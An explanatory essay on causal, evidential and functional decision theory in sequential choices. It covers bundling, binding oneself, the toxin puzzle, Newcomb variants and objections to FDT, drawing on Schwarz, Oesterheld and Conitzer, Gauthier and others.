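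Suppose there is no contract, the coin has landed tails, and the predictor asks for the money. CDT and EDT recommend refusing, since paying now loses $100 and gains nothing. FDT recommends paying because, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, a policy of paying is worth $4,900 on average, compared with $50 for a policy of refusing.

The theories agree again if the predictor makes the forecast by running the player in a trial. If the coin lands heads, the predictor runs the player, tells the player that it landed tails, records the response and rolls back the run. A player who hears "tails" is then as likely to be in the trial after heads as in the real game after tails. If the player cares about the final balance, paying is again worth $4,950, the same as the contract.

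## Does bundling several choices into one change the advice of causal decision theory?

Bundling several choices into one can change the advice of causal decision theory (CDT), even when nothing happens between the choices. A CDT agent treats its present choice differently from its later ones, and combining them into one transaction removes that difference. This benefits the agent in some cases but not others, often depending on whether it chooses the bundle before or after someone predicts its choices.

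### When bundling should make no difference

Suppose a trader can buy a token for $100 on one exchange and sell it for $103 on another. In an atomic transaction, she chooses both steps together and makes $3. Otherwise, she buys first and then decides whether to sell. She can predict that she will want to sell, so she buys the token and makes the same $3. The transaction protects her from a crash or a price change between the steps, but she doesn't need it to make sure she will choose to sell.

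Philosophers call this kind of agreement between plans and later choices dynamic consistency. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz defines it using two terms. A plan is "choosable" if the agent could rationally settle on it in advance, being sure of following it, and "implementable" if the agent could rationally do what it prescribes at each step. Dynamic consistency means that the choosable plans and the implementable plans are the same.

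Nobody expects this to hold in all circumstances. Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, requires it only of agents who are certain that they will stay rational, keep their desires and learn nothing unexpected. For example, evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends different choices before and after a player looks into transparent boxes, but the player has learned something in between.

CDT can violate dynamic consistency without any such excuse. An agent following CDT judges its present options only by their effects, but it uses all its evidence, as an observer would, when it predicts a later choice or looks back on an earlier one. In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed (2018) blames this special treatment of the present choice for the sequences in which CDT leads to a guaranteed loss.

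### A seller who predicts the buyer

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, begin with a single choice, which they call Adversarial Offer. A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller forecast what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her forecast is right with probability 0.75. The buyer has no source of randomness that she couldn't predict.

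Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities, before he chooses, that the seller forecast a purchase of box 1 and of box 2. Box 1 contains money unless she forecast box 1, so the probability that it is full is 1 − p₁. For box 2 it is 1 − p₂. Since p₁ and p₂ add up to at most 1, they can't both exceed one half, and at least one box has an even chance or better of being full. Under CDT, the expected gain from buying that box is at least:

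½ × $3 − $1 = +$0.50

But whichever box he buys, the seller foresaw the purchase with probability 0.75, and then the box is empty. His average result is:

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

CDT therefore recommends buying a box, and the buyer loses 25 cents on average even though he understands the offer. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is worth only 75 cents, and he could have worked this out beforehand. EDT recommends buying nothing.

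The usual defence of two-boxers is that they make the best of a poor situation. That defence is harder to use here because the buyer could have walked away without losing anything.

The seller doesn't need to be very accurate. If she predicted the buyer's choice correctly only 51% of the time, she could put $2.02 in the box she expects him not to buy. He would still expect to gain at least a cent, and she would make about a cent per sale on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that most people follow patterns in rock-paper-scissors that an opponent can exploit. One online program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

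### Paying to avoid the offer

In the two-stage version, the seller makes her forecast on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she lets the buyer pay $0.20 to cancel the offer. He can't commit on Monday to a particular choice on Tuesday.

If the buyer follows CDT and knows it, he expects to buy a box on Tuesday. On Monday he treats that purchase as a future event to predict, so he values it as an observer would, at −$0.25. Paying $0.20 looks better, so he pays. He loses 20 cents for certain, though he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

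Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this worse than the other cases in which agents pay to restrict themselves. In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends that players bind themselves to taking one box only until the predictor makes the forecast, because after that they can no longer influence it. Here the seller made her forecast on Sunday, so the agent's influence over it doesn't change between Monday and Tuesday.

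Suppose the buyer can bundle the two decisions into one binding plan. The plan can influence the forecast if he chooses it on Saturday, but not if he waits until Monday. The table assumes that the seller forecasts bound buyers with the usual accuracy and, for Monday, that the buyer thinks the seller is equally likely to have forecast either box.

| Plan | Value under CDT on Saturday | Value under CDT on Monday |
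|---|---|---|
| Pay to cancel the offer | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Buy box 1 | −$0.25 | +$0.50 |
| Buy box 2 | −$0.25 | +$0.50 |
| Pay nothing and buy nothing | **$0** | $0 |

On Saturday, CDT recommends paying nothing and buying nothing. Without the bundle, that plan wasn't really open to the buyer, because he knew on Monday that he wouldn't follow it on Tuesday.

If the choices are bundled on Monday, this plan is also an option, and it beats paying to cancel by 20 cents whatever the boxes contain. But bundling returns the buyer to the one-stage offer, where buying a box looks better still, so he loses 25 cents on average instead of 20 cents for certain.

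A real atomic transaction could also help him on Monday or Tuesday by rolling back the purchase whenever the box was empty. He would then pay $1 only for a box containing $3. If the seller still predicted his attempts as accurately as before, he would gain 0.25 × $2 = $0.50 on average, less any execution fee. This gain would come from the refund, not the bundling, and no sensible seller would agree to the refund.

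### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed's 2014 book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, contains a puzzle called Newcomb insurance, in which the second choice is a bet on whether the predictor forecast the first correctly. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing otherwise. The player chooses one box or both, then must bet before looking inside. Betting that the forecast was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

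| Plan | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

The choices can be analyzed one at a time, starting with the bet. If the predictor's accuracy R exceeds 0.75, betting "right" has a positive expected value of 100R − 75 dollars, whatever the player did earlier, so CDT and EDT both recommend it. A player who knows this treats only the first and third rows as possible when choosing boxes. CDT then recommends one box if the player thinks the predictor probably forecast one-boxing, and both boxes if the player thinks it probably forecast two-boxing. Because the predictor is usually right, making either choice strengthens the player's belief in the forecast that supports it.

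So the player ends up in the first or third row. But under both forecasts, the fourth row pays $50 more than the first, and the second pays $50 more than the third. If the player chose a whole plan at once, CDT would reject both of the plans it leads to when the player chooses in stages. Ahmed uses this against two-boxers who say that a one-boxer could have done better, since a player who follows CDT here could also have done better.

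Bundling doesn't change EDT's advice in this case. At R = 0.8, the four plans in the table are worth $85, $75, $25 and $15, in that order, so EDT recommends taking one box and betting on "right" either way.

Schwarz agrees that CDT gives different advice in the two versions, but denies that this is a fault. When the choices are separate, a player carrying out the first row could reach the fourth only by changing both choices, but controls only one at a time. In the bundled version the player controls both at once, so the fourth row becomes an option.

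But it is not stable. A player who settles on the fourth row intends to take both boxes, which suggests that the opaque box is empty and makes the second row look better. Settling on the second row suggests that the box is full, which makes the fourth look better again. On Schwarz's view, a player can rationally choose only an option that still looks best once chosen, so the player can't rationally choose any plan in the table. If the predictor can't foresee how the player's indecision will end, the player should remain undecided between the second and fourth rows. Remaining undecided is worth $75 on average.

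With separate choices and a nearly perfect predictor, a player can settle on one box, expecting to bet "right" and collect $125. Settling on both boxes is also stable, but yields only $25. Schwarz favours a version of CDT that picks the best stable option, so his player takes one box.

Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* adds the option of tossing a fair coin to choose the boxes. The predictor can foresee that the player will toss it, but not how it will land. A player who chooses a whole plan can now settle only on tossing the coin and betting "wrong". This pays $125 on average if the opaque box is full and $25 if it is empty. The two are equally likely, so the plan is worth $75. A player who makes the choices separately still gets $125.

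The power to bundle therefore costs this player $50. Whatever the box contains, the coin plan does at least as well as taking one box and betting "right", which loses $75 if the box is empty. But the predictor fills the box less often for people who choose whole plans. Schwarz proves that, apart from some unusual cases, his favoured version of CDT makes a choosable plan impossible to implement only when control over all the choices at once is bad news of this sort.

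His results apply to plans chosen after the prediction. If the player could commit to the whole plan before the prediction and the predictor responded to it, CDT would use the same probabilities as EDT and recommend taking one box and betting on "right".

### Could anyone run this game?

Neal argues that nobody could set up Newcomb insurance by ordinary means. A predictor who sorts people into categories might do well in Newcomb's problem, partly because a player who has decided to take both boxes has no reason to reconsider. In the insurance game, however, a player who applies CDT to whole plans keeps reconsidering.

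Neal imagines a display that reads "1" or "2" and a button that switches it. A bell rings when ten minutes remain, and the number showing when a hidden timer runs out becomes the player's choice. The player has a reason to press the button whether leaning towards one box or both. The display therefore shows each number about half the time, so the final choice depends on exactly when the timer runs out.

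A predictor who relies on categories can't identify that moment, so they would be right about such a player only half the time. The predictor's accuracy must be above 0.75, or the player has no reason to bet "right". Neal concludes that even an accuracy of 0.8 would require a detailed simulation of the player's thoughts. The player might then be the simulation, so taking one box and betting "right" is the only single plan that still looks best under CDT once chosen. The plan is worth about $125, and the player has no reason to abandon it when the time comes to bet.

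The argument works well against players who choose whole plans. But Neal acknowledges that a player who reasons backwards from the bet does settle on an answer, though he doubts that a first impression of the forecast should decide so much. A predictor might forecast the players who reason backwards from their categories, and fail with those who choose whole plans. That would violate Neal's condition that every reasonable player can trust the stated accuracy, but it would still create the conflict for some reasonable players.

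Neal also restricts his problem to human players. As Oesterheld and Conitzer note, a seller who knows a deterministic program's source code can predict it perfectly, so Neal's argument gives little reassurance to anyone writing software that follows CDT.

### A missing power or a bad step?

Defenders of CDT can say that every step was rational, and that losses over several stages show only that the agent cannot bind its later choices. Gallow defends CDT this way in an example of his own. A player picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one, with A following C. A predictor who is right 80% of the time has forecast which box the player will end up with. The predicted box is empty, the next one contains $100, and the remaining one contains a bill for $100 that the player must pay.

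Once the player has picked a box, they can only keep it or switch to the next one, which CDT values at $70 more. The player therefore pays the $60 fee to switch, whichever box they picked first. The final box is worth nothing on average, so the player ends up $60 poorer. Bundling the choices would prevent this even after the forecast, because picking the final box directly always saves the fee.

Gallow accepts the loss as an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". The player at each stage resembles a separate person, and separate people can ruin a shared pasture even when each acts rationally. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, objects that no such tragedy can arise among people who all care only about the total, and the player wants the same total at both stages. Schwarz thinks the set-up instead favours followers of EDT, much as Newcomb's problem does. Someone who will keep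 the first box finds it empty, while someone who will exchange it probably has the bill.

EDT also has difficulties with sequences of choices. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a case in which followers of EDT predictably do worse than followers of CDT. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, on the assumptions behind these charges of inconsistency, any theory that satisfies two attractive postulates is open to a similar charge. A loss over several stages is therefore weak evidence against CDT in particular.

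The defence also explains Monday's payment to the seller well. In one variant that Oesterheld and Conitzer describe, the buyer's wife makes the decision on Monday. The couple share a bank account and both follow CDT. She pays the 20 cents, which is sensible because she can't stop her husband from buying a box on Tuesday. Even a follower of EDT would pay on Monday if he knew that he would follow CDT the next day.

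But this puts the blame on Tuesday's decision, which is the one-stage offer. In that offer, the buyer has no later self to restrain. He would have bound himself to refuse if he could have done so before the forecast, but whether he should now act as if he had is a separate debate. He can refuse without any power to bind himself, since refusing is one of his options. If he loses money, it is because CDT ranks buying a box above keeping his dollar.

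Schwarz denies that CDT, properly understood, recommends the purchase. Once the buyer settles on one box, the other looks better, so neither is a stable choice. Refusing isn't stable either, because a buyer who expects to refuse should think both boxes are probably full. If the seller can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, he will find money half the time and gain 50 cents on average. If she can foresee it, Schwarz finds no stable answer and relies on the intuition that refusing is better than buying.

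That intuition is sound, but it doesn't come from CDT's formula. Neal suggests investigating whether his argument about unpredictable indecision also rules out Adversarial Offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply to defences of this kind by changing the offer. If the seller can see the buyer toss a coin, or detect him choosing at random in his head, she can empty both boxes. Randomising then has a negative expected value under CDT, so he goes back to choosing a box in a way she can predict.

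They also consider a change to CDT that would keep the buyer from losing money. He could use several sets of probabilities instead of one, and judge each option by its expected payoff under the set least favorable to it. Each box is probably empty under one of these sets, so he would buy neither. In Newcomb's problem he would still take both boxes, because taking both gains him an extra $1,000 under every set.

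## If binding oneself pays, is it rational to act as if bound?

Before the predictor makes its forecast, an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would pay a great deal for something that forces it to take one box, and afterwards it would pay to be free of it. Both sides of the debate accept this but disagree about what an unbound agent should do. Some philosophers think it should do what it would have bound itself to do, while others think a useful disposition can lead to an irrational act.

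### What the agent would pay

Suppose that on Sunday an agent learns that a predictor with accuracy 0.9 will make a forecast on Monday and present the two boxes on Tuesday. The agent follows CDT and knows it, so it expects to take both boxes unless something binds it. Binding itself on Sunday would fix what it does on Tuesday, whatever it then prefers.

At this accuracy, two-boxers average $101,000 and one-boxers $900,000. Binding oneself on Sunday makes a one-box forecast on Monday more likely, so an agent using CDT counts the full $799,000 difference as a benefit of binding and would pay up to that amount for it. For any accuracy R, the most the agent would pay is (2R − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which reaches zero at R = 0.5005. This assumes that the predictor forecasts bound agents no more accurately than others. If it could see the binding and always forecast bound agents correctly, the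 maximum would rise to $899,000.

By Monday evening the forecast has been made, and the same offer is worth −$1,000. An agent that doesn't know whether the predictor has made its forecast should accept free binding if there is more than a 1 in 800 chance that it hasn't.

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that anyone who can commit to one-boxing before the forecast should do so. He takes his notion of binding from a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who used it to defend standard decision theory. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one after another within two minutes. She gains by eating each piece, whatever she does with the others, but she will lose her place in Eden if she eats infinitely many. Both CDT and evidential decision theory (EDT) tell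 her to accept every piece. Arntzenius and his colleagues blame the resulting loss on her inability to bind herself rather than on the theories.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence because it shows only that Eve would be all right in a different situation, one in which she could bind herself. Her inability to do so would excuse the theories only if no rule could save her without binding, and Meacham thinks that some rules can.

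Meacham also separates two things that "binding" might mean. An agent might have an extra option, such as a device or contract that takes it straight to the result of a plan. Or it might have unusual willpower and always carry out what it plans. Willpower doesn't help an agent that follows CDT at every step, because an agent that carries out a plan that conflicts with CDT has stopped following CDT. Such an agent needs a device such as an atomic transaction.

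### Doing what one would have bound oneself to do

David Gauthier proposed in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a disposition to choose is rational if its holder can expect to do at least as well with it as with any other, and that acting on a rational disposition is rational too. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, restates this as the rule that an agent should now do what a plan prescribes if following that plan had the highest expected value at some earlier time. Greene points out that this rule doesn't specify the earlier time. The best plan as of Sunday is to take one box, but as of Monday evening it is to take both.

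For Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" (1990), the relevant time is when the agent actually resolved on the plan. An agent that hears about the predictor on Sunday can resolve to take one box and should then keep to it. But in the usual Newcomb story, the player learns of the prediction only when the boxes appear and so has no earlier chance to resolve on a plan. Under McClennen's rule, as under CDT, that player should take both boxes.

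Even a player with fair warning may wonder why the earlier resolution should count. Bermúdez (2010) objects that resolute choice looks compelling from one perspective but has to guide action from another. Resolute people do better over the whole sequence, but the person in front of the boxes has to choose now, when the benefit of having resolved is in the past.

Meacham replaces actual resolutions with hypothetical ones. He defines a comprehensive strategy as a rule that assigns an act to every possible decision problem, and scores each strategy CS by its "cohesive expected utility":

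CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

Here w is a possible world, iu(w) is how much the agent initially valued w, and ic(w : CS) is the probability of w under the agent's initial beliefs, supposing it follows the strategy. The agent then does whatever the best strategy prescribes for its present problem. It doesn't need foresight, willpower or any earlier promise to itself. It still uses what it has learned, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for agents with different evidence.

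Meacham leaves open whether the supposition should be causal or evidential, and Greene objects to both readings. On the evidential reading, the theory implies that people should not smoke in the lesion case. On the causal reading, a strategy of one-boxing helps only if the forecast has not yet been made, so the agent must ask how likely that was according to its initial beliefs. If "initial" means the beliefs one should have with no evidence at all, it is hard to see how anyone could assign a probability to the time being before noon on July 1, 2017. Yet the theory recommends one-boxing only if that probability exceeds about 0.001 for a nearly perfect predictor, or 1/800 for the predictor described above.

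Meacham presents the theory as an attractive rival to the standard ones but doesn't claim that it beats them. He admits, for instance, that it implies an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar should go there, because her best strategy is to go and not drink, even though she expects to drink once she arrives.

Functional decision theory (FDT) needs no starting date, because it takes into account any forecast based on the agent's decision procedure, no matter when the predictor made it. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that real commitments take foresight and can require a lot of resources. Greene quotes a line from their manuscript: "FDT agents simply act as they would have ideally pre-committed to act."

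### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case that tests whether people can act as if bound when nothing binds them. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a reliable brain scanner detects the intention, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, and you are then free not to drink.

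You would happily accept a day's illness for a million dollars, so you would drink if you had to. But you will know tomorrow afternoon that the money has either arrived or not, and that drinking can't change this, so you can foresee that you will have no reason to drink. Planning to change your mind after midnight doesn't help, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink.

Your son suggests arranging a penalty, such as a contract that gives everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't drink the toxin. The billionaire's agreement forbids such incentives, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. Without them, Kavka thinks you can't form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty, because an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink, but you have no reason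 to drink, and you can't intend something at will any more than you can believe it at will.

An atomic transaction would remove the puzzle by changing the deal. If a transaction could stay open overnight, as future monitors would allow, the million could arrive provisionally in the morning, and the transaction would commit only if you drank in the afternoon. You would then have a reason to drink, so you could easily intend to. But you would be paid for drinking, which makes the scanner unnecessary, whereas Kavka's billionaire pays for the intention alone.

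FDT treats the original deal differently. If the scanner detects what your decision procedure will output tomorrow, then under FDT the output "drink" has good results at midnight as well as bad ones in the afternoon. The reason for intending to drink is then also a reason for drinking, so there is no longer the gap Kavka described between the two. People will count this against FDT if they find it absurd to drink when the money is already in the bank, and in its favour if they find it absurd to miss out on a million dollars by being rational.

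Gauthier later looked for a position in between. As Greene reports, his 1993 view was that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never committed to the plan. Applying that test to cases already described gives the following results, if the predictors are right about an uncommitted agent:

| Case | If the agent carries out the plan | If it had never committed | Gauthier's later test |
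|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin, with the million in the bank | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | No money, no illness | Drink |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, safe in the city | Alive, $1,000 poorer | Dead in the desert | Pay the driver |
| Transparent boxes, with the million visible | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Take one box |
| Blackmail, after a policy of refusing has failed to deter it | Ruined | $1 poorer | Pay the blackmailer |
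| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | $100 poorer | No loss | Refuse |

FDT recommends carrying out the plan in all five. Gauthier's test separates assurances, which have already brought the agent a benefit, from threats and gambles that have failed. This fits many people's intuitions, but it gives up some of the advantages of being bound. A blackmailer who knows the target will pay once threatened has no reason to hold back. Greene criticises the later view for failing in cases involving threats.

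### Was the decision already made?

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) tries to get the million without giving up CDT. He had defended two-boxing since 1976 with the usual reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, but it had come to sound "self-pitying" to him.

His argument depends on separating a decision from the act that carries it out. Ordinary diagrams of Newcomb's problem show only the act, the forecast and the payout. Spohn adds a point for the decision itself, by which he means the whole state of mind that ends in an intention. Ellery Eells had already drawn a similar diagram to support his case for two-boxing, with some unknown earlier factor influencing both the forecast and the player's state of mind. Spohn makes the decision itself the common cause:

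- decision → forecast → contents of the opaque box → payout
- decision → act → payout

Every arrow represents ordinary causation, and none runs backwards in time. Because the decision causes the forecast, CDT recommends deciding to take one box, and the act merely follows from that decision.

A variant of the smoking lesion shows the difference. Suppose the desire to smoke causes cancer by some route other than smoking. Spohn argues that a rational person should then not have the desire, and so should not smoke.

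Spohn's account works well for the toxin puzzle. The billionaire asks for a decision by midnight, and Spohn thinks that being decided includes refusing to reconsider. You decide tonight because a million dollars outweighs the illness, and tomorrow you drink the toxin without further thought. Kavka would doubt that you can do this at will, but the order of events is right.

In Newcomb's problem, the player seems to decide only after the forecast. Spohn answers that a rational player may have been committed to one box all along and discovers this by deliberating. People believe many things they have never considered, such as that no polar bears roam Africa, and they may be committed to decisions in the same way. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account, and it is, because a player who is still undecided in front of the boxes can't assume that an earlier decision caused the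 forecast, and one who discovers a settled commitment has nothing left to choose. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* replies to Spohn with a different model that also supports taking one box, by adding non-causal knowledge to the causal diagram.

Spohn's diagram fits a borrower on a blockchain much better than it fits a surprised player. The borrower's programmer decides whether the code will repay, and anyone can run or read the finished code before the transaction starts. When the code grants permission, it only carries out that decision.

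### Good dispositions and irrational acts

Schwarz accepts that an ideally rational agent might bind itself on Sunday and leave with one box on Tuesday. In his view, though, the agent has turned its later self into an automaton that executes a plan, so it doesn't decide on Tuesday to take one box. Rational agents can therefore end up one-boxing, but nobody can rationally decide to do so in front of the boxes.

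In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog uses an example to draw the same distinction. A predictor puts everyone into a deep sleep and wakes you only if it predicts that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no further benefit. It is right 99.9% of the time. You have now been awake for thirty years. Under FDT, you should cut off the leg. Bentham's Bulldog finds this crazy, since you can't be put back to sleep.

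The example has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with waking in place of the rescue and the leg in place of the $1,000. Under Gauthier's later test, you should also cut off the leg, because otherwise you would have stayed asleep. The example is therefore an objection to paying the driver because of what the disposition to pay has already brought, but not to paying out of gratitude or honesty.

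Bentham's Bulldog adds that decision theories concern which decisions are rational, not which dispositions are desirable or how to program an AI. A reader on the forum LessWrong called this winning the argument by definition. The reader has a point, because Gauthier and his critics disagree about whether an act's rationality can depend on the disposition behind it.

Defenders of FDT usually appeal to results. Schwarz answers with a case called Newcomb's Revenge. A player again faces a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque one. This time a demon has tried to detect what the player would do in the original Newcomb's problem, and has put a million in the opaque box only for those who would take both boxes there. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. If the predictors never err, the payoffs are:

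| What the player would do in Newcomb's problem | Payoff in Newcomb's problem | Payoff in Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

A player who will face one of the two games does better being disposed to one-box only if the chance that it is the original exceeds about 0.50025. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does better only in problems where the outcome depends on what the agent does, or would do, in that same problem. Newcomb's Revenge doesn't meet this condition, but Schwarz considers it no less fair. A reader of his blog gave a better reply, which is that people often offer trust based on how they judge someone's character, while demons who reward the untrustworthy are rare.

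Greene agrees that success matters but insists that it must generalise. EDT's followers do well in the original Newcomb's problem, but this doesn't vindicate EDT, because they end up poor when the boxes are transparent. They also do worse than followers of CDT in a case from Arntzenius that Meacham describes. The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether they will win it.

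CDT recommends backing the Yankees every time, for an expected profit of $7. A bettor who follows EDT and hears "you will win" prefers to win $2 with the Red Sox, and one who hears "you will lose" prefers to lose only $1 with the Red Sox. EDT's followers therefore back the Red Sox every time and expect to lose $7. If they could bind themselves before hearing the prediction, they would choose the Yankees.

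Greene treats the dispute over Newcomb's problem as a disagreement about whether to test acts or decision theories. If an experimenter varies the act while keeping the forecast fixed, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. If the experimenter instead varies the agent's decision theory before the forecast, theories that recommend one box bring far more. Both experiments measure causal effects, so a person can favour one-boxing without giving up causal reasoning. Neither experiment supports refraining from smoking in the lesion case, since neither the act nor the theory affects who has the lesion.

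Greene excludes tests that reward or punish people for the theory they hold. If a demon killed everyone who followed CDT, that wouldn't count against CDT, just as poisoning patients wouldn't count against their flu treatment. But the exclusion doesn't cover Newcomb's Revenge, because the demon there rewards a predicted choice, whatever theory produces it. Greene finds none of the existing proposals entirely satisfactory and suspects that no theory does best in every permissible test. If so, the appeal to results depends partly on which problems agents are likely to meet.

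Schwarz suggests that success in ordinary life might not require a new decision theory. An engineer could instead change what the agent wants. A CDT agent that cares about other people will often cooperate, and a vengeful one will refuse to pay blackmailers. A hitchhiker who values keeping promises at more than $1,000 will pay the driver. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that problem almost never comes up.

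### Which side does the atomic transaction support?

Repaying is a flash borrower's best act at the moment of choice, so the borrower needs no unusual decision theory to repay. It is also what the borrower would have bound itself to do. Gauthier and his critics disagree about which of these two standards is correct, but an atomic transaction can't show which one is, because repaying meets both.

It does show how to produce the result by causal means. Suppose that an agent facing Newcomb's problem can lodge a $2,000 deposit with a smart contract, which returns it only if the agent leaves the transparent box behind. The contract always works and charges $20. With the deposit at stake, CDT recommends taking one box. If the predictor has an accuracy of 0.99 and takes the contract into account, the expected payoffs are:

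| Agent | Contract available before the forecast | Contract available only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Lodges the deposit: $989,980 | Declines: $11,000 |
| FDT | Declines: $990,000 | Declines: $990,000 |

A defender of CDT will look at the middle column and credit the mechanism, which lets a CDT agent come within $20 of the best result without ever acting against its own preferences. If the mechanism is missing, the agent has no reason to act as though it existed, just as a borrower has no financial reason to repay an anonymous lender who forgot to write the check that enforces repayment. This reading assumes that somebody offers a mechanism in time and that, when nobody does, we should still judge an act by what it causes.

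A defender of FDT will point to the last column and the $20, since an agent with a good decision procedure gets the million even if nobody sells it a contract. This assumes that the predictor responds to the procedure itself and that the agent will follow it when the time comes. It also overlooks the work of inspecting the procedure. A flash lender needs to know nothing about the borrower, but a lender who relied on the borrower's decision procedure would have to examine it. FDT therefore saves the cost of enforcement only where someone has already done the work needed to predict well.

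### Is FDT a theory at all?

Bentham's Bulldog objects less to FDT's recommendations than to its lack of content. FDT needs an account of what would follow if a fixed procedure gave a different output, and Yudkowsky and Soares left that question open. *Cheating Death in Damascus* explains that, in the scenarios an FDT agent imagines, every instance of the same function changes together. This covers a predictor that runs an exact copy of the player's algorithm, but a predictor will usually run something that is only similar. Bentham's Bulldog sees no fact that could settle whether the predictor's algorithm would also have changed if the player's had, impossibly, given the other answer. On this view, FDT would give no advice even in the standard Newcomb's problem.

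Repairing this by asking how likely the predictor's answer would be, given the player's, brings back the smoking lesion problem, because the output "smoke" is also evidence of having the lesion. Counting only correlations between algorithms doesn't help either. Bentham's Bulldog imagines an algorithm that checks people for the lesion and, if it finds one, damages their health and makes them likelier to smoke. That algorithm's output correlates with smoking, but refraining from smoking wouldn't help anyone.

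It may be unclear whether two algorithms are the same. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and vice versa. The two calculators compute the same thing in different notation if the minus sign means "positive" in that country, but different things if it means "negative". MacAskill concludes that whether the algorithms are the same depends on how people interpret the display.

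Schwarz has a related worry about impossible suppositions. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a contradiction. If FDT recommends taking one box, then supposing that it recommends taking two is contradictory, and would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it is full. He suggests supposing instead that one is the kind of agent who takes both boxes, which is possible. FDT would then come close to Gauthier's theory of dispositions.

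Defenders have answered with a pragmatic version of FDT that avoids the general question. The agent starts from CDT's recommendation, then looks for processes elsewhere that appear to match its own way of deciding. It checks for a match the way programmers establish that two pieces of code do the same job: by comparing the code, testing both on many inputs, and checking a predictor's record, if possible with randomised trials. The two calculators match, since a simple relabelling turns one into the other, but a gene doesn't, because no test would show it changing with the agent's decision. The agent departs from CDT only when it finds a match it can use to its advantage.

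The match needn't be certain. Let q be the probability that the predictor's process really does mirror the agent's. If it does, one box brings $1,000,000 and both bring $1,000. If it doesn't, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more, whatever they contain:

Advantage of one box = q × $999,000 − (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 − $1,000

One-boxing is better when q exceeds 0.001, the same threshold as for the enforcement probability e in the atomic version of Newcomb's problem. In both cases, the million depends on the choice with some probability, and otherwise the choice doesn't affect it.

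This version gives definite advice in many cases where the critics said that FDT gives none. But the advice depends on the agent's skill at finding matches, so two agents in the same position may rightly choose differently. The calculation also assumes, without argument, that where there is a match, the agent may treat the predictor's output as changing with its own. A two-boxer who accepts that the processes match will still deny that the forecast can change now.

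Another proposal is to concede the word "rational" to the critics and treat FDT as a theory of commitment. Decision theory would be about which act is rational, and commitment theory would be about how people should make their later selves act irrationally. According to this proposal, everyone should immediately make one general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made it would pay Parfit's driver and even take the box with the bomb, while agreeing that these acts look irrational on their own.

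The proposal explains why the two camps talk past each other, and it doesn't require any strange beliefs about changing the past. But it does require the kind of willpower that Kavka doubted we have. It also doesn't explain why CDT agents would commit once the forecast has been made. They value a commitment by its effects, and a commitment made today has no effect on a forecast made yesterday.

### An agent that rewrites itself

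The gap is clearest for a program that can edit its own code. Suppose a CDT program will rewrite itself at noon on Monday and play two Newcomb games on Tuesday. The predictor in one game read the program's code on Sunday, and the predictor in the other will read it on Monday evening. Both are 99% accurate, and the program knows which predictor is in which game.

The rewrite will affect Monday evening's forecast, so CDT recommends code that takes one box in that game. The rewrite can't affect Sunday's forecast, so for the game that uses Sunday's forecast, the program calculates that taking both boxes will earn $1,000 more, whatever the opaque box contains. It therefore writes an exception for that game into its new code.

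| Program | Game with Sunday's forecast | Game with Monday evening's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, never rewritten | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT, rewritten at noon on Monday | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| FDT from the start | $990,000 | $990,000 |

Strictly, the exception depends on the date of the code the predictor uses, not the date of the forecast. The program would also make the exception for a later forecast based on a copy of Sunday's code.

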